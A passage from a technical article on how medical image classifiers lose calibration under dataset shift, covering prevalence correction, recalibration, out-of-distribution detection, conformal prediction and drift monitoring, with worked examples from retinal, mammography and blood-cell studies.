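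The comparison was also uneven, because EfficientNet-B0 has 4 million parameters, compared with 303 million for RETFound and 878 million for MedSigLIP, and MedSigLIP received four times as many pixels per image. Hekler's results are the better guide for a developer who fine-tunes an ImageNet network, because all four networks started from ImageNet weights and used the same fine-tuning procedure. They don't show that a CNN would be better calibrated than a transformer pretrained on medical images.

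## What happens to the probabilities when the data change?

Developers calibrate a network by adjusting its scores to match the outcomes of patients at one hospital. The adjustment works at another hospital only if patients with the same score are just as likely to be ill there. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-recognition network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.5% on images from the sources used to calibrate it and 16.2% on images from another source.

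### How each kind of shift affects a score

Suppose a classifier gives only two scores, 80% and 20%, and half of the patients at its home hospital are ill. It gives the 80% score to 80 of every 100 ill patients and 20 of every 100 healthy ones, so both scores are perfectly calibrated. The table shows what share of patients with each score would be ill after each of the five kinds of shift that Castro and colleagues distinguished.

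| Shift | What changes in this example | Ill, at a score of 80% | Ill, at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 80% | 20% |
| Prevalence | Only 5% of patients are ill | 17% | 1% |
| Acquisition | On a new scanner, half of the high scores turn into low ones, among ill and healthy alike | 80% | 40% |
| Manifestation | The disease is milder, so only 60% of ill patients get the high score | 75% | 33% |
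| Population | 90% of the low-scoring patients are old instead of 50%; 30% of the old ones are ill and 10% of the young ones | 80% | 28% |
| Annotation | Local doctors count one in eight of the healthy low-scoring patients as ill | 80% | 30% |

If the referral threshold is 25%, patients to whom the network assigns a 20% probability can be sent home at the first hospital. In the last four rows, patients with the same score should see a specialist.

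Developers can calculate only the prevalence row in advance, using a single number that the hospital may already know. Even an ideal classifier needs correcting when prevalence changes, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out. The other errors depend on details of the scanner, the patients or the doctors, and developers usually need local outcomes to measure them.

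Recalibrating on local outcomes after an annotation shift makes the scores agree with the local doctors, whether or not the doctors are right. Two hospitals may also use different lists of diagnoses. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tested methods that estimate prevalence from a model's predictions in a case where the new site's labeling standard did not include one of the classes. The methods did not detect this, so the correction had to come from the dataset's documentation.

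### Correcting for a new prevalence

Bayes' theorem gives the correction for a pure change of prevalence. Written in odds, where a probability p corresponds to p/(1 − p), it is

odds of disease given the image = prevalence odds × P(image | ill) / P(image | healthy)

The last factor measures how much more common such an image is among ill people than among healthy ones. If ill people look the same at both hospitals, and healthy people do too, this factor doesn't change. Only the prevalence odds do, so

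new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A model trained at 50% prevalence might give a score of 80% to a patient in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill. The score corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The prevalence odds fall from 1 to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, so the corrected odds are 4/19, or 0.21, and the corrected probability is 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would be about 4%. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* uses the term "prevalence trap" for building a model on an artificially balanced dataset and then using it in clinics where fewer than 1% of patients have the disease.

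The correction subtracts the same constant, here 2.9, from every patient's logit, which temperature scaling can't do. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The old prevalence in the formula has to be the one the scores reflect. If 10% of the patients in a dataset are ill but the developer trained the model on equal numbers of images from ill and healthy patients, the right value is 50%, unless a later calibration step has corrected for the balancing.

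In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of correction on 30 public medical tasks, including X-rays, MRI and retinal photographs. For each task they fine-tuned a ResNet-34 from ImageNet weights, using balanced classes. They then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. The calibration error grew with the imbalance, even with temperature scaling.

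Their own method uses a constant for each class as well as the temperature. To fit these numbers, they weight each held-out image by the ratio of its class's new prevalence to its old one, so that a balanced set reflects the new, unbalanced prevalences. This kept the calibration error close to zero at every level of imbalance and reduced the total penalty for wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The method requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no labeled images from the new site, and small errors in the estimate made the results only slightly worse. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data did not transfer to the unbalanced data.

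The test sets came from the same collections as the training images, so the disease looked the same in both by design. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumption holds, but not how often the assumption holds between hospitals. Few researchers make any correction. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

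### Estimating the prevalence from unlabeled images

A hospital that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from the scores. In the example above, 23% of the patients at the 5% clinic get the high score and 77% get the low one, so the average score is 34%, which is the first estimate of the prevalence. Correcting all the scores for a prevalence of 34% brings their average down to 24%, which is the second estimate. Repeating the correction with each new estimate eventually leads to 5%, where the estimate stops changing.

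In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) proved that this procedure finds the prevalence under which the observed scores are most likely. The procedure assumes that the scores were calibrated at the original site. They tested it on retinal photographs in five grades, changing the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50% or 90%. With 1,500 images available for calibration, the procedure raised accuracy by 2.2 and 1.6 percentage points when they used the raw scores. When they first calibrated the scores with a temperature and a constant for each class, the gains were 4.6 and 3.7 points. With a temperature alone, they were 2.7 and 2.1 points.

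This test also used a simulated shift. If a new scanner raises everybody's scores, the procedure will wrongly indicate an outbreak, because it cannot distinguish the two causes. The more recent method in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also assumes that each class looks the same at both sites.

### When the disease looks different

In medicine, when prevalence changes, the mix of mild and severe cases usually changes too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how this affects a test's accuracy. Many diseases vary in severity, and doctors count a patient as ill above some cutoff. Tests make most of their errors on people close to the cutoff. A specialist clinic sees many advanced cases, which are easy to detect, while a larger share of cases in the general population are borderline.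 A test developed in the clinic will therefore usually have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it for screening.

They give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. The first study compares patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people who came to its orthopedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. A family doctor whose patients have a prevalence of 10% would calculate that a positive result is right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which means a positive result is right only 50% of the time. The doctor used the correct prevalence both times, so the error in the first calculation comes entirely from the difference in patients between the two studies.

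Diabetic retinopathy fits this description, since its five grades divide a continuous process and "referable" begins at the third. A hospital's image collection may contain many advanced cases, while a screening program may see mostly early ones. Correcting for prevalence adjusts for only part of this change, but it is still worth doing, because ignoring a tenfold difference in prevalence would usually cause a larger error than correcting for it imperfectly.

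### From India to France

A classifier's sensitivity can fall at a new hospital because it ranks images less accurately or because its threshold no longer fits, and recalibration can fix only the second problem. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They took an EfficientNet-B0 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4, using 2,930 Indian photographs from the APTOS set. They then tested it on 366 other APTOS photographs and on 1,744 French photographs from Messidor-2, a collection they had not used to train the model or set thresholds.

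| Measure | APTOS (India) | Messidor-2 (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for referable disease | 92.7% | 35.0% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| AUC for referable disease | 98.4% | 79.5% |
| Kappa for the five grades | 0.873 | 0.455 |
| Kappa after refitting the cutoffs between grades | 0.884 | 0.583 |
| Best threshold for referable disease | 18.7% | 0.7% |

(Kappa measures agreement with the reference grades, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here penalizes an error by the square of its distance in grades.)

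The network classified 86% of the French photographs as healthy, whereas 58% were healthy according to the reference grades. The threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity was 18.7% in India and 0.7% in France (last row of the table), so even French patients whom the network ranked as relatively suspicious got very low probabilities. These probabilities were already far too low, and the correction for prevalence would have lowered them further, because referable disease was rarer in the French photographs (26%) than in the Indian test set (37%).

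To find out how much a better threshold would help, the team set it on four fifths of the French photographs, using their labels, and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every photograph had been in the test group. Sensitivity rose to 67.6%, but specificity fell to 77.7%. In numbers of images:

| Decisions on the French photographs | Missed, of 457 referable | False alarms, of 1,287 others |
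|---|---|---|
| Original network | 297 | 44 |
| With a threshold fitted to French labels | about 148 | about 287 |
| If the sensitivity and specificity in India had held | about 33 | about 79 |

The new threshold halves the number of missed cases but produces more than six times as many false alarms. The remaining gap to the last row is due to lost discrimination. Another threshold would give a different balance of missed cases and false alarms, but none could reduce both to the Indian level when the AUC is 79.5%. The five-grade results are consistent with this, since refitting the cutoffs recovered only about a third of the lost kappa.

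The result also depended on the random seed. The team trained the network four times with different seeds. Kappa in India stayed between 0.873 and 0.893, but in France kappa ranged from 0.327 to 0.455 and sensitivity from 16% to 35%. The run that scored best in India scored worst in France. The main results in the tables come from the run that did best in France, so they understate the typical loss.

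Part of the loss could have come from image processing. Before training, the team applied CLAHE, which strengthens local contrast, to every photograph. In an earlier version of the work, they had mistakenly skipped this step for the French images. When they skipped it again with the same network, kappa fell from 0.455 to 0.326, sensitivity from 35.0% to 21.9% and AUC from 79.5% to 75.0%. A hospital that installed this network without the contrast step would lose discrimination as well as calibration, even if its cameras and patients caused no problems.

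The network was also very sensitive to color. Swapping the red and blue channels at test time cut kappa from 0.873 to 0.700 in India and from 0.455 to 0.074 in France. The team's software normally loaded the channels in the order blue, green, red, the reverse of what networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive. This order can't directly explain the difference between the countries, because it was the same for all images. But the order, and the lack of ImageNet's usual rescaling of pixel values, may have made the network more fragile than it needed to be.

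Leakage did not explain the gap. The team compared small versions of the images and found that 29 Indian test photographs had a near-identical copy in the training set and three had one in the validation set. Removing these and two repeated test images lowered kappa in India from 0.873 to 0.866.

A large drop in performance seems typical for this pair of collections, but its exact size depends on the network. Boumeshed and colleagues cite a study by Sheng and colleagues in which a more elaborate version of EfficientNet-B0, used with the same two collections, had a kappa of 0.642 in France. The frozen EfficientNet-B0 that Poyrazer's team tested had an AUC of 74.5% on the same French photographs. The graders in the two countries may also have applied different standards, and the study can't separate this effect from differences in cameras or patients.

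### Preparing for an unknown hospital

Developers often don't have labeled images from the hospitals that will use their network. Roschewitz and colleagues looked for methods that improve calibration at new sites without such images. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four tasks were medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from two American hospitals, diabetic retinopathy in photographs from the United States, France and India, and cancer in tissue slides with different stains. The other four used everyday images, such as animals and drawings.

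They trained six network designs, including ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, from random weights. They also fine-tuned four foundation models on every task, and a fifth, BiomedCLIP, on the medical tasks. The fine-tuned foundation models were clearly better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, both on images from the training source and on images from elsewhere. Size does not explain the difference, because a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

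None of the CNNs among the study's 420 models was pretrained, so the results don't show that a foundation model would be better calibrated than the usual ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The ResNet might fall between the two groups, but that is a guess.

To fit the temperature, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images, about one for every ten. They gave each photograph the same target, an equal probability for every class. Surprisingly, ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images improved calibration at new sites on all eight tasks. It did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for this purpose.

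Unrelated photographs can help reduce overconfidence at a new hospital. In the earlier example of 100 held-out images with 88 correct predictions, the best temperature was about 2, which gave a confidence of 88%. If we add ten photographs of textures on which the network is equally confident, with a target of 50% for each class, the best temperature rises to about 2.4 and the confidence on every image falls to 85%. If accuracy at a new hospital is 80%, the network is then 5 points too confident instead of 8. But at the original hospital, where accuracy is still 88%, it is 3 points underconfident.

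The study found the same drawback on several of its tasks, including the retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue slides, where methods that improved calibration elsewhere often worsened it at the original site. In effect, the extra images make the network less confident everywhere. They contain no information about the new hospital, so they help only because networks usually become overconfident there, and they would worsen the calibration of a network that was underconfident there.

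For ensembles of three networks, however, the texture images often made calibration worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each network before averaging gave the best calibration at new sites.

The study suggests combining label smoothing with entropy regularization when developers can't correct the scores after training, for example because they have no images to spare. Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, this combination had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks, and neither method did as well alone.

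### Aligning the scores of a new scanner

A hospital that has replaced its scanner but still sees the same kind of patients can use unlabeled images from the new scanner to correct the scores. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) does this by matching scores by rank. For example, if a patient's score is higher than 90% of the scores from the new scanner, the method replaces it with the score that ranked higher than 90% of those from the old one. About 250 mammography cases from the new scanner were enough for the correction.

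They tested this with a ResNet-50 that detects breast cancer. On three unfamiliar scanners, its AUC held up but its balance of sensitivity and specificity shifted, and the alignment largely restored that balance. The network's ECE was 13% on the reference images, 29% on a new scanner and 14% after the alignment. The method therefore returned calibration to nearly its original level, which was not especially good.

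Matching by rank assumes that the disease is about as common among the new scanner's patients as among the old one's. Suppose the classifier flagged 5% of patients on the old scanner and flags 10% on the new one because cancer is twice as common at the new scanner's clinic. The alignment would push half of the flagged patients back below the threshold. A hospital can't detect this difference in prevalence from the scores alone, but if it knows about the difference, it can choose reference images with matching prevalence.

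### Fifteen frozen encoders on blood cells

Laboratories identify types of white blood cells under the microscope, but their scanners, cameras and stains differ. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (August 2026) tested 15 frozen encoders on this task. Some had been pretrained on images of blood cells or tissue, and others, including a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, on general images. For each encoder, they trained a small classifier on images of five cell types from one collection and tested it on three others.

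On held-out images from the training collection, every encoder had a macro-F1 of at least 0.98. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and macro-F1 averages it over the cell types. On the other collections, macro-F1 fell by 34% to 72%. The ResNet-50 dropped from 0.98 to between 0.30 and 0.42. The encoder that did best on the held-out images, a large model pretrained on blood cells, ranked tenth of 15 on one of the other collections.

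Calibration also got much worse, with the average ECE rising from 0.4% to 35%. A temperature fitted on the training collection reduced it only to 32%, much as Wang found for breast ultrasound. The scores were already well calibrated on that collection, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and barely changed them. A temperature fitted with all the labels of the new collection reduced the ECE to 7%.

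A few labels worked nearly as well as all of them. With 16 labeled images from the new collection, the ECE was 10%, and with 32 it was 9%. A rough temperature is good enough when the error to be removed is 35 points. The advice to use a few hundred images for temperature scaling matters more when a network is only 3 points off and needs a precise temperature.

The new temperature did not change any classification. With one of the encoders, for example, the classifier labelled 57% of the lymphocytes in one collection as neutrophils, and it would still do so after recalibration, but with less confidence.

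Sharma and Tapadiva resampled the new collections to six different mixes of cells, which gave 18 test scenarios. A standard correction for prevalence lowered the average macro-F1 in all of them. Part of the drop occurs because macro-F1 weights rare and common cell types equally, while the correction favors common ones. The correction also has to estimate the new mix from the predictions, which the new scanners had made unreliable.

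They had more success adjusting the encoders' features. Each scanner mainly shifted the average value of each feature, so one can subtract the new scanner's averages before classifying. But most white cells in a normal blood sample are neutrophils, so the averages also reflect the mix of cells. With a realistic mix, subtracting them lowered macro-F1 by 0.07. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore averaged the features within each predicted cell type, then across the types. This raised macro-F1 by 0.06 on average, without any labels. Together with the original temperature, it reduced the ECE from 35% to 25%, which is still far too high to rely on the probabilities.

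### The limits of recalibration

For a two-class task, recalibration can change every score, but the usual methods never place a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one. They can therefore correct a misplaced threshold and probabilities that are too high, too low or too extreme, but they can't recover lost discrimination between the two classes.

Differences in image processing are worth correcting first, because this can improve the ranking as well as the probabilities. In the study of French photographs, restoring the contrast step raised the AUC by 4.5 points, which adjusting the scores could not have done. If the AUC is still too low, the developer needs better training data or a different network.

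How a hospital can correct the probabilities also depends on how many labeled images it has. The blood cell study needed only 32, but it fitted a single temperature to a network with very large errors. In a screening program where 2% of people have the disease, a random sample of 32 images will more likely than not contain no cases. A hospital would have to follow up about 2,500 people to collect 50 cases. Until then, the prevalence formula may be the only correction available, and it is right only to the extent that the disease and the images have stayed the same.

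## Can unreliable predictions and drifting data be detected?

A hospital can correct a classifier's scores only if it knows that something is wrong. Sometimes the classifier is likely to fail on a single image, which a doctor should read instead. At other times the whole stream of images has changed, for example after a software update, although no single image looks odd. Detecting these two problems requires different methods.

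### Referring doubtful cases

In selective prediction, the classifier decides only the cases in which its confidence exceeds a cutoff, and a doctor decides the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier keeps, and risk is its error rate on them. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, but only 30 on the 800 images with the highest confidence. At 80% coverage, its risk is 3.75%, and the 200 referred images contain the other 70 errors. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible cutoff gives the risk-coverage curve. A smaller area under this curve means confidence is better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

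The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, which temperature scaling doesn't change in a two-class task, so temperature scaling can't improve the curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly reduced expected calibration error but did not bring the curve closer to the best possible one. As the test data moved further from the training data, low confidence also became less reliable for identifying difficult images.

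A cutoff chosen at one hospital may not deliver the same accuracy at another. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) averaged the outputs of three fine-tuned CNNs to sort retinal photographs from Bangladesh into nine classes. They set the cutoff on validation images so that the combined model would be right on 95% of the photographs it kept, then applied the same cutoff to two other collections.

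| Test photographs | Accuracy on all | Share kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh (internal) | 90.9% | 88% | 94.7% |
| JSIEC, China | 77.3% | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD, India | 57.5% | 59% | 66.5% |

The cutoff referred more of the unfamiliar photographs, but about 260 of the roughly 770 RFMiD photographs it let through had the wrong diagnosis.

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, found the same problem with a more cautious system. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the predictions of five networks differ too much or if their average probability of cancer is intermediate. It referred 31% of internal images, and 95% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy were malignant. With the same settings, it referred 63% of images from another collection, yet only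 62% of the nodules it recommended for biopsy were malignant.

Malignant nodules were also rarer in the external collection (38% against 71%), but that alone would have lowered the figure only to about 83%. The rest of the drop came from worse decisions. The system recommended a biopsy for 22% of the benign external nodules, up from 10%, and for 58% of the malignant ones, down from 80%. It advised against a biopsy for only six of the 614 external images, none of which showed a malignant nodule.

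On internal images, the ensemble's ordinary confidence was a better warning sign than disagreement among its networks. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.031 for confidence and 0.045 for disagreement. This is consistent with *ShiftGuard* (2026), which describes softmax confidence as a strong baseline for finding misclassified images.

When images are badly degraded, even a network's more confident predictions can often be wrong. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their small malaria network, MalariaNet, on images of blood cells degraded with blur, noise and color changes. In two of three runs, the network was right on about 83% of all cells and on 93% to 95% of the half with the highest confidence. In the run with the worst degradation, it was right on 61% of all cells and only 71% of the more confident half.

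### Recognizing unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector asks a different question, namely whether an image resembles the training data at all. Low softmax confidence is the simplest sign that it doesn't. However, softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4 and 0 give 98% confidence, and so do logits of 1 and −3, although the second image produced a much weaker response. The energy score keeps this information:

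energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

It is −4.0 for the first image and −1.0 for the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar image.

The third approach ignores the logits and measures distance in feature space. In ResNet-50, for example, each image is a point with 2,048 coordinates just before the output layer. The developer calculates the average point μ of each class in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features f is

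D = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest class. Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, use this method. It counts a deviation as large only if that feature normally varies little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.5, a deviation of two units adds a distance of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

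In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detectors on three medical tasks, using networks they had fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The unfamiliar images were similar enough to the familiar ones to be dangerous. They included cells from other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brain scans showing strokes or tumors instead of Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the AUC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images.

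| Detector | Tumor cells | Surgical instruments | Brain MRI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Softmax confidence and energy were nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar images. In the instrument task, when the network classified an image as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for frames from robotic operations on pigs. At a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted about 92% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 51% for the Mahalanobis distance.

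Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the 96.1% in the last row is misleadingly good. This detector also uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colors, so it easily detects a new scanner or stain. It did much worse on cells of another cancer type from the same scanner and laboratory, where only the biology had changed. Its developers also tuned the weight given to each layer on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital may not have.

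Distance also worked best for He and colleagues, who tested whether detectors could separate the malaria cells in their own collection from those of another site, which had a different species of parasite. The AUC was 78% for softmax confidence, 81% for energy and 97% for the Mahalanobis distance. A compressed version of the distance detector flagged 93% of the other site's cells but only 6% of their own. A flag doesn't show that the classification is wrong, though, so a clinic at the other site would have to send almost every cell to an expert, including those the network classifies correctly.

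Completely unrelated images may be easier to catch, but not in every task. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outer eye, and even chest X-rays, can end up in a retinal screening system, and suggests that simple methods may be enough to reject them. That is plausible because retinal photographs all look alike. But the network for gallbladder instruments was more confident on images of bowel polyps and eye surgery than on familiar images, and the Mahalanobis distance computed from its last features had an AUC of only 51%.

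### Why shortcut errors escape

All these methods can miss an error caused by a shortcut. Suppose a network that identifies a collapsed lung by the chest drain receives an X-ray of a patient whose lung is intact and whose drain removes fluid. The drain produces a large logit for collapsed lung, so the network makes the wrong prediction with high confidence and low energy. The image's features lie close to those of the many training images with drains, so the Mahalanobis distance is also small.

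Benchmarks of unfamiliar images can't test whether a detector catches shortcut errors, because the images that cause these errors aren't unfamiliar. Finding them requires labeled test cases in which the shortcut and the disease occur separately. Gutbrod and colleagues found a related weakness: detectors often missed moderate smoke in surgical images, probably because a network trained to recognize instruments hardly encodes the background. A detector that uses the classifier's features can't detect something those features leave out.

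### Conformal prediction

A referral cutoff gives no guarantee about the cases it keeps. Conformal prediction gives one by returning a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 80% of the time, and needs labeled calibration cases that the network did not see in training. A small example with nine retinal photographs shows the steps:

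1. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct grade. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target, and round up. Here (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.70.
3. For a new photograph, include every grade whose score would be 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

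If the network gives a new photograph 3% for no disease, 10% for mild, 45% for moderate, 35% for severe and 7% for the most advanced grade, the set is {moderate, severe}. A photograph with 92% for no disease gets the set {no disease}.

The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source, its score for the correct grade is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being one of the eight lowest, and in those cases the set contains the correct grade. The network doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, but a poor network will produce large sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases, a 90% target would require every set to include all the grades.

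The argument needs exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Photographs from another hospital usually violate this condition. The guarantee is also only an average over all patients. If 5% of them have severe disease, the sets could omit the correct grade for every one of them and still reach 95% coverage. (Coverage here means how often the set contains the right answer, not the share of cases the classifier keeps.)

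Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) tested both limits in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*. They fine-tuned networks on APTOS photographs, calibrated the prediction sets on 366 other APTOS photographs, and tested them on IDRiD, a collection from another Indian clinic. Severe disease made up about 5% of the training photographs and 18% of IDRiD. The table shows the results for EfficientNet-B0 with a 90% coverage target.

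| Method | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage of severe disease, IDRiD | Average set size, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each grade, as above | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.4 |
| Adding up grades from most to least likely | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.6 |
| Ordinal: neighboring grades only | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.9 |

Every method met the target on APTOS and missed it on IDRiD, and results were worst for severe disease. The ordinal method starts from the most likely grade and adds whichever neighboring grade is more likely, so it can return {mild, moderate, severe} but not {mild, severe}. Severe is the fourth of five grades, so a set that extends in either direction often includes it. The ordinal method had no advantage for the most advanced grade, which is at the end of the scale.

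Larger sets explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. With ResNet-50 and a 95% target, the ordinal method raised coverage of severe disease from 75.0% to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.9 to 3.0 grades. A set with three of the five grades doesn't help a doctor much, though. On the French Messidor-2 photographs, a vision transformer with a 90% target reached only 68% coverage even with the ordinal method.

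A hospital can restore the average guarantee by recalibrating on its own labeled cases, as long as future patients resemble them. With 100 such cases, the actual coverage of 90% prediction sets would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the target.

### Many cells from one slide

Exchangeability can also fail within one hospital. He and colleagues used about 3,600 calibration cells to calculate an upper limit on the error rate for degraded images that a small restoration network had cleaned up. The limit was supposed to hold with 95% confidence, but the cells came from only 30 blood slides, and cells on the same slide share stain and lighting.

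Treating the cells as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, but when the team regrouped the slides 200 times, the limit held in only 40 of the trials. Treating each slide as one observation gave a limit of 25.2%, and the limit held in all 200. The trials drew on the same small pool of slides, so this result doesn't prove that the limit would hold for new ones.

The choice of unit can reverse a decision. The error rate without restoration was 23.9%. An upper limit of 5.4% on the error rate with restoration would seem to prove that restoration helps, but an upper limit of 25.2% would not. The team estimates that proving an improvement of the size they observed would take 38 independent slides.

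The same clustering did less harm to the conformal cutoff for flagging unfamiliar cells. Average coverage was exactly the 95% target, and coverage in most trials was between 93.2% and 96.5%. With independent cells, that range would have been roughly 94% to 96%. Clustering therefore made each calibration less dependable but did not lower average coverage.

### Monitoring a stream of images

To check whether the data have drifted, a hospital can monitor the images, the classifier's scores and, once it knows the diagnoses, the classifier's performance. Scores are the easiest to monitor. In the study of Bangladeshi photographs, 88% of the study's own images scored above the confidence cutoff, compared with 59% of images in the RFMiD collection. A clinic could see this warning sign without knowing any diagnoses.

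The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test makes such comparisons more systematic. For each possible score, it compares the share of old images that score lower with the share of new images that do, and takes the largest gap. With 2,000 old images and 500 new ones, a gap of about 7 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The hospital can monitor the images themselves by passing old and new ones through a pretrained encoder and comparing their features. One common test, maximum mean discrepancy, checks whether images are more similar within each group than between the two groups. It then shuffles the images between the groups many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

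*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared these tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Score tests were best at detecting a change in prevalence, but in samples of 250 mammography exams they detected only 25% of scanner changes, while most feature tests detected at least 80%. Score tests also missed nearly all changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients. The best encoders were trained on unlabeled images, and training on everyday photographs worked about as well as training on medical images.

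The team then used both tests to identify the kind of shift. After detecting a change, their method estimates the new prevalence from the scores and resamples the old images to match it. If the features no longer differ, only prevalence has changed. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and a second comparison of the scores shows whether prevalence has changed too. With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of pure prevalence shifts and 89% of changes in scanner or image source. When both had changed, it needed 1,000 images to reach 85%.

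This is useful because correcting for prevalence when the scanner has changed can make the probabilities worse. But the team created the shifts by resampling existing collections. The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and it can't detect an annotation shift, because new labeling rules don't change the images or the scores. If the disease itself looks different, the estimate of prevalence may be wrong.

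### Why rare diseases slow everything down

Only diagnoses can show directly whether performance has fallen. In a breast cancer screening program with 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, a classifier that detects 7 of the 8 has a sensitivity of 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 98%. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% with reasonable certainty requires about 70 cancers, or almost 9,000 screens, which takes about nine months at 1,000 screens a month. The real delay is longer, because a cancer that everybody missed may not be found until the next screening or until the patient has symptoms.

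An increase in false positives shows up much sooner. If the classifier normally flags 5% of 1,000 screens a month, chance rarely moves that rate by more than 1.4 percentage points, so a rise to 8% would stand out within a month.

Monitoring the classifier's scores doesn't solve the problem of having few cancers. If cancers doubled from 8 to 16 per 1,000 screens, the distribution of scores would shift by at most 0.8 percentage points, even with a perfect classifier. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 29,000 new screens to find a shift of that size significant. The mammography experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues used breast density rather than cancer, so their success with 500 images doesn't apply to cancer screening.

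### False alarms and harmless drift

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about one in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed. A department that runs it every week can expect two or three false alarms a year, and one that tests 20 measures every week can expect about one a week. In the study by Roschewitz's team, the false alarm rate was close to 5% for most datasets but higher for mammograms. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes.

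An alarm can also be correct but unimportant. A new scanner may produce slightly different images without affecting any diagnosis, and a higher proportion of women among the patients may not make a pneumonia classifier less accurate. The encoders most sensitive to subtle changes will probably raise the most alarms of this kind. Using the classifier's own features would reduce these alarms, but those features may also miss changes that matter.

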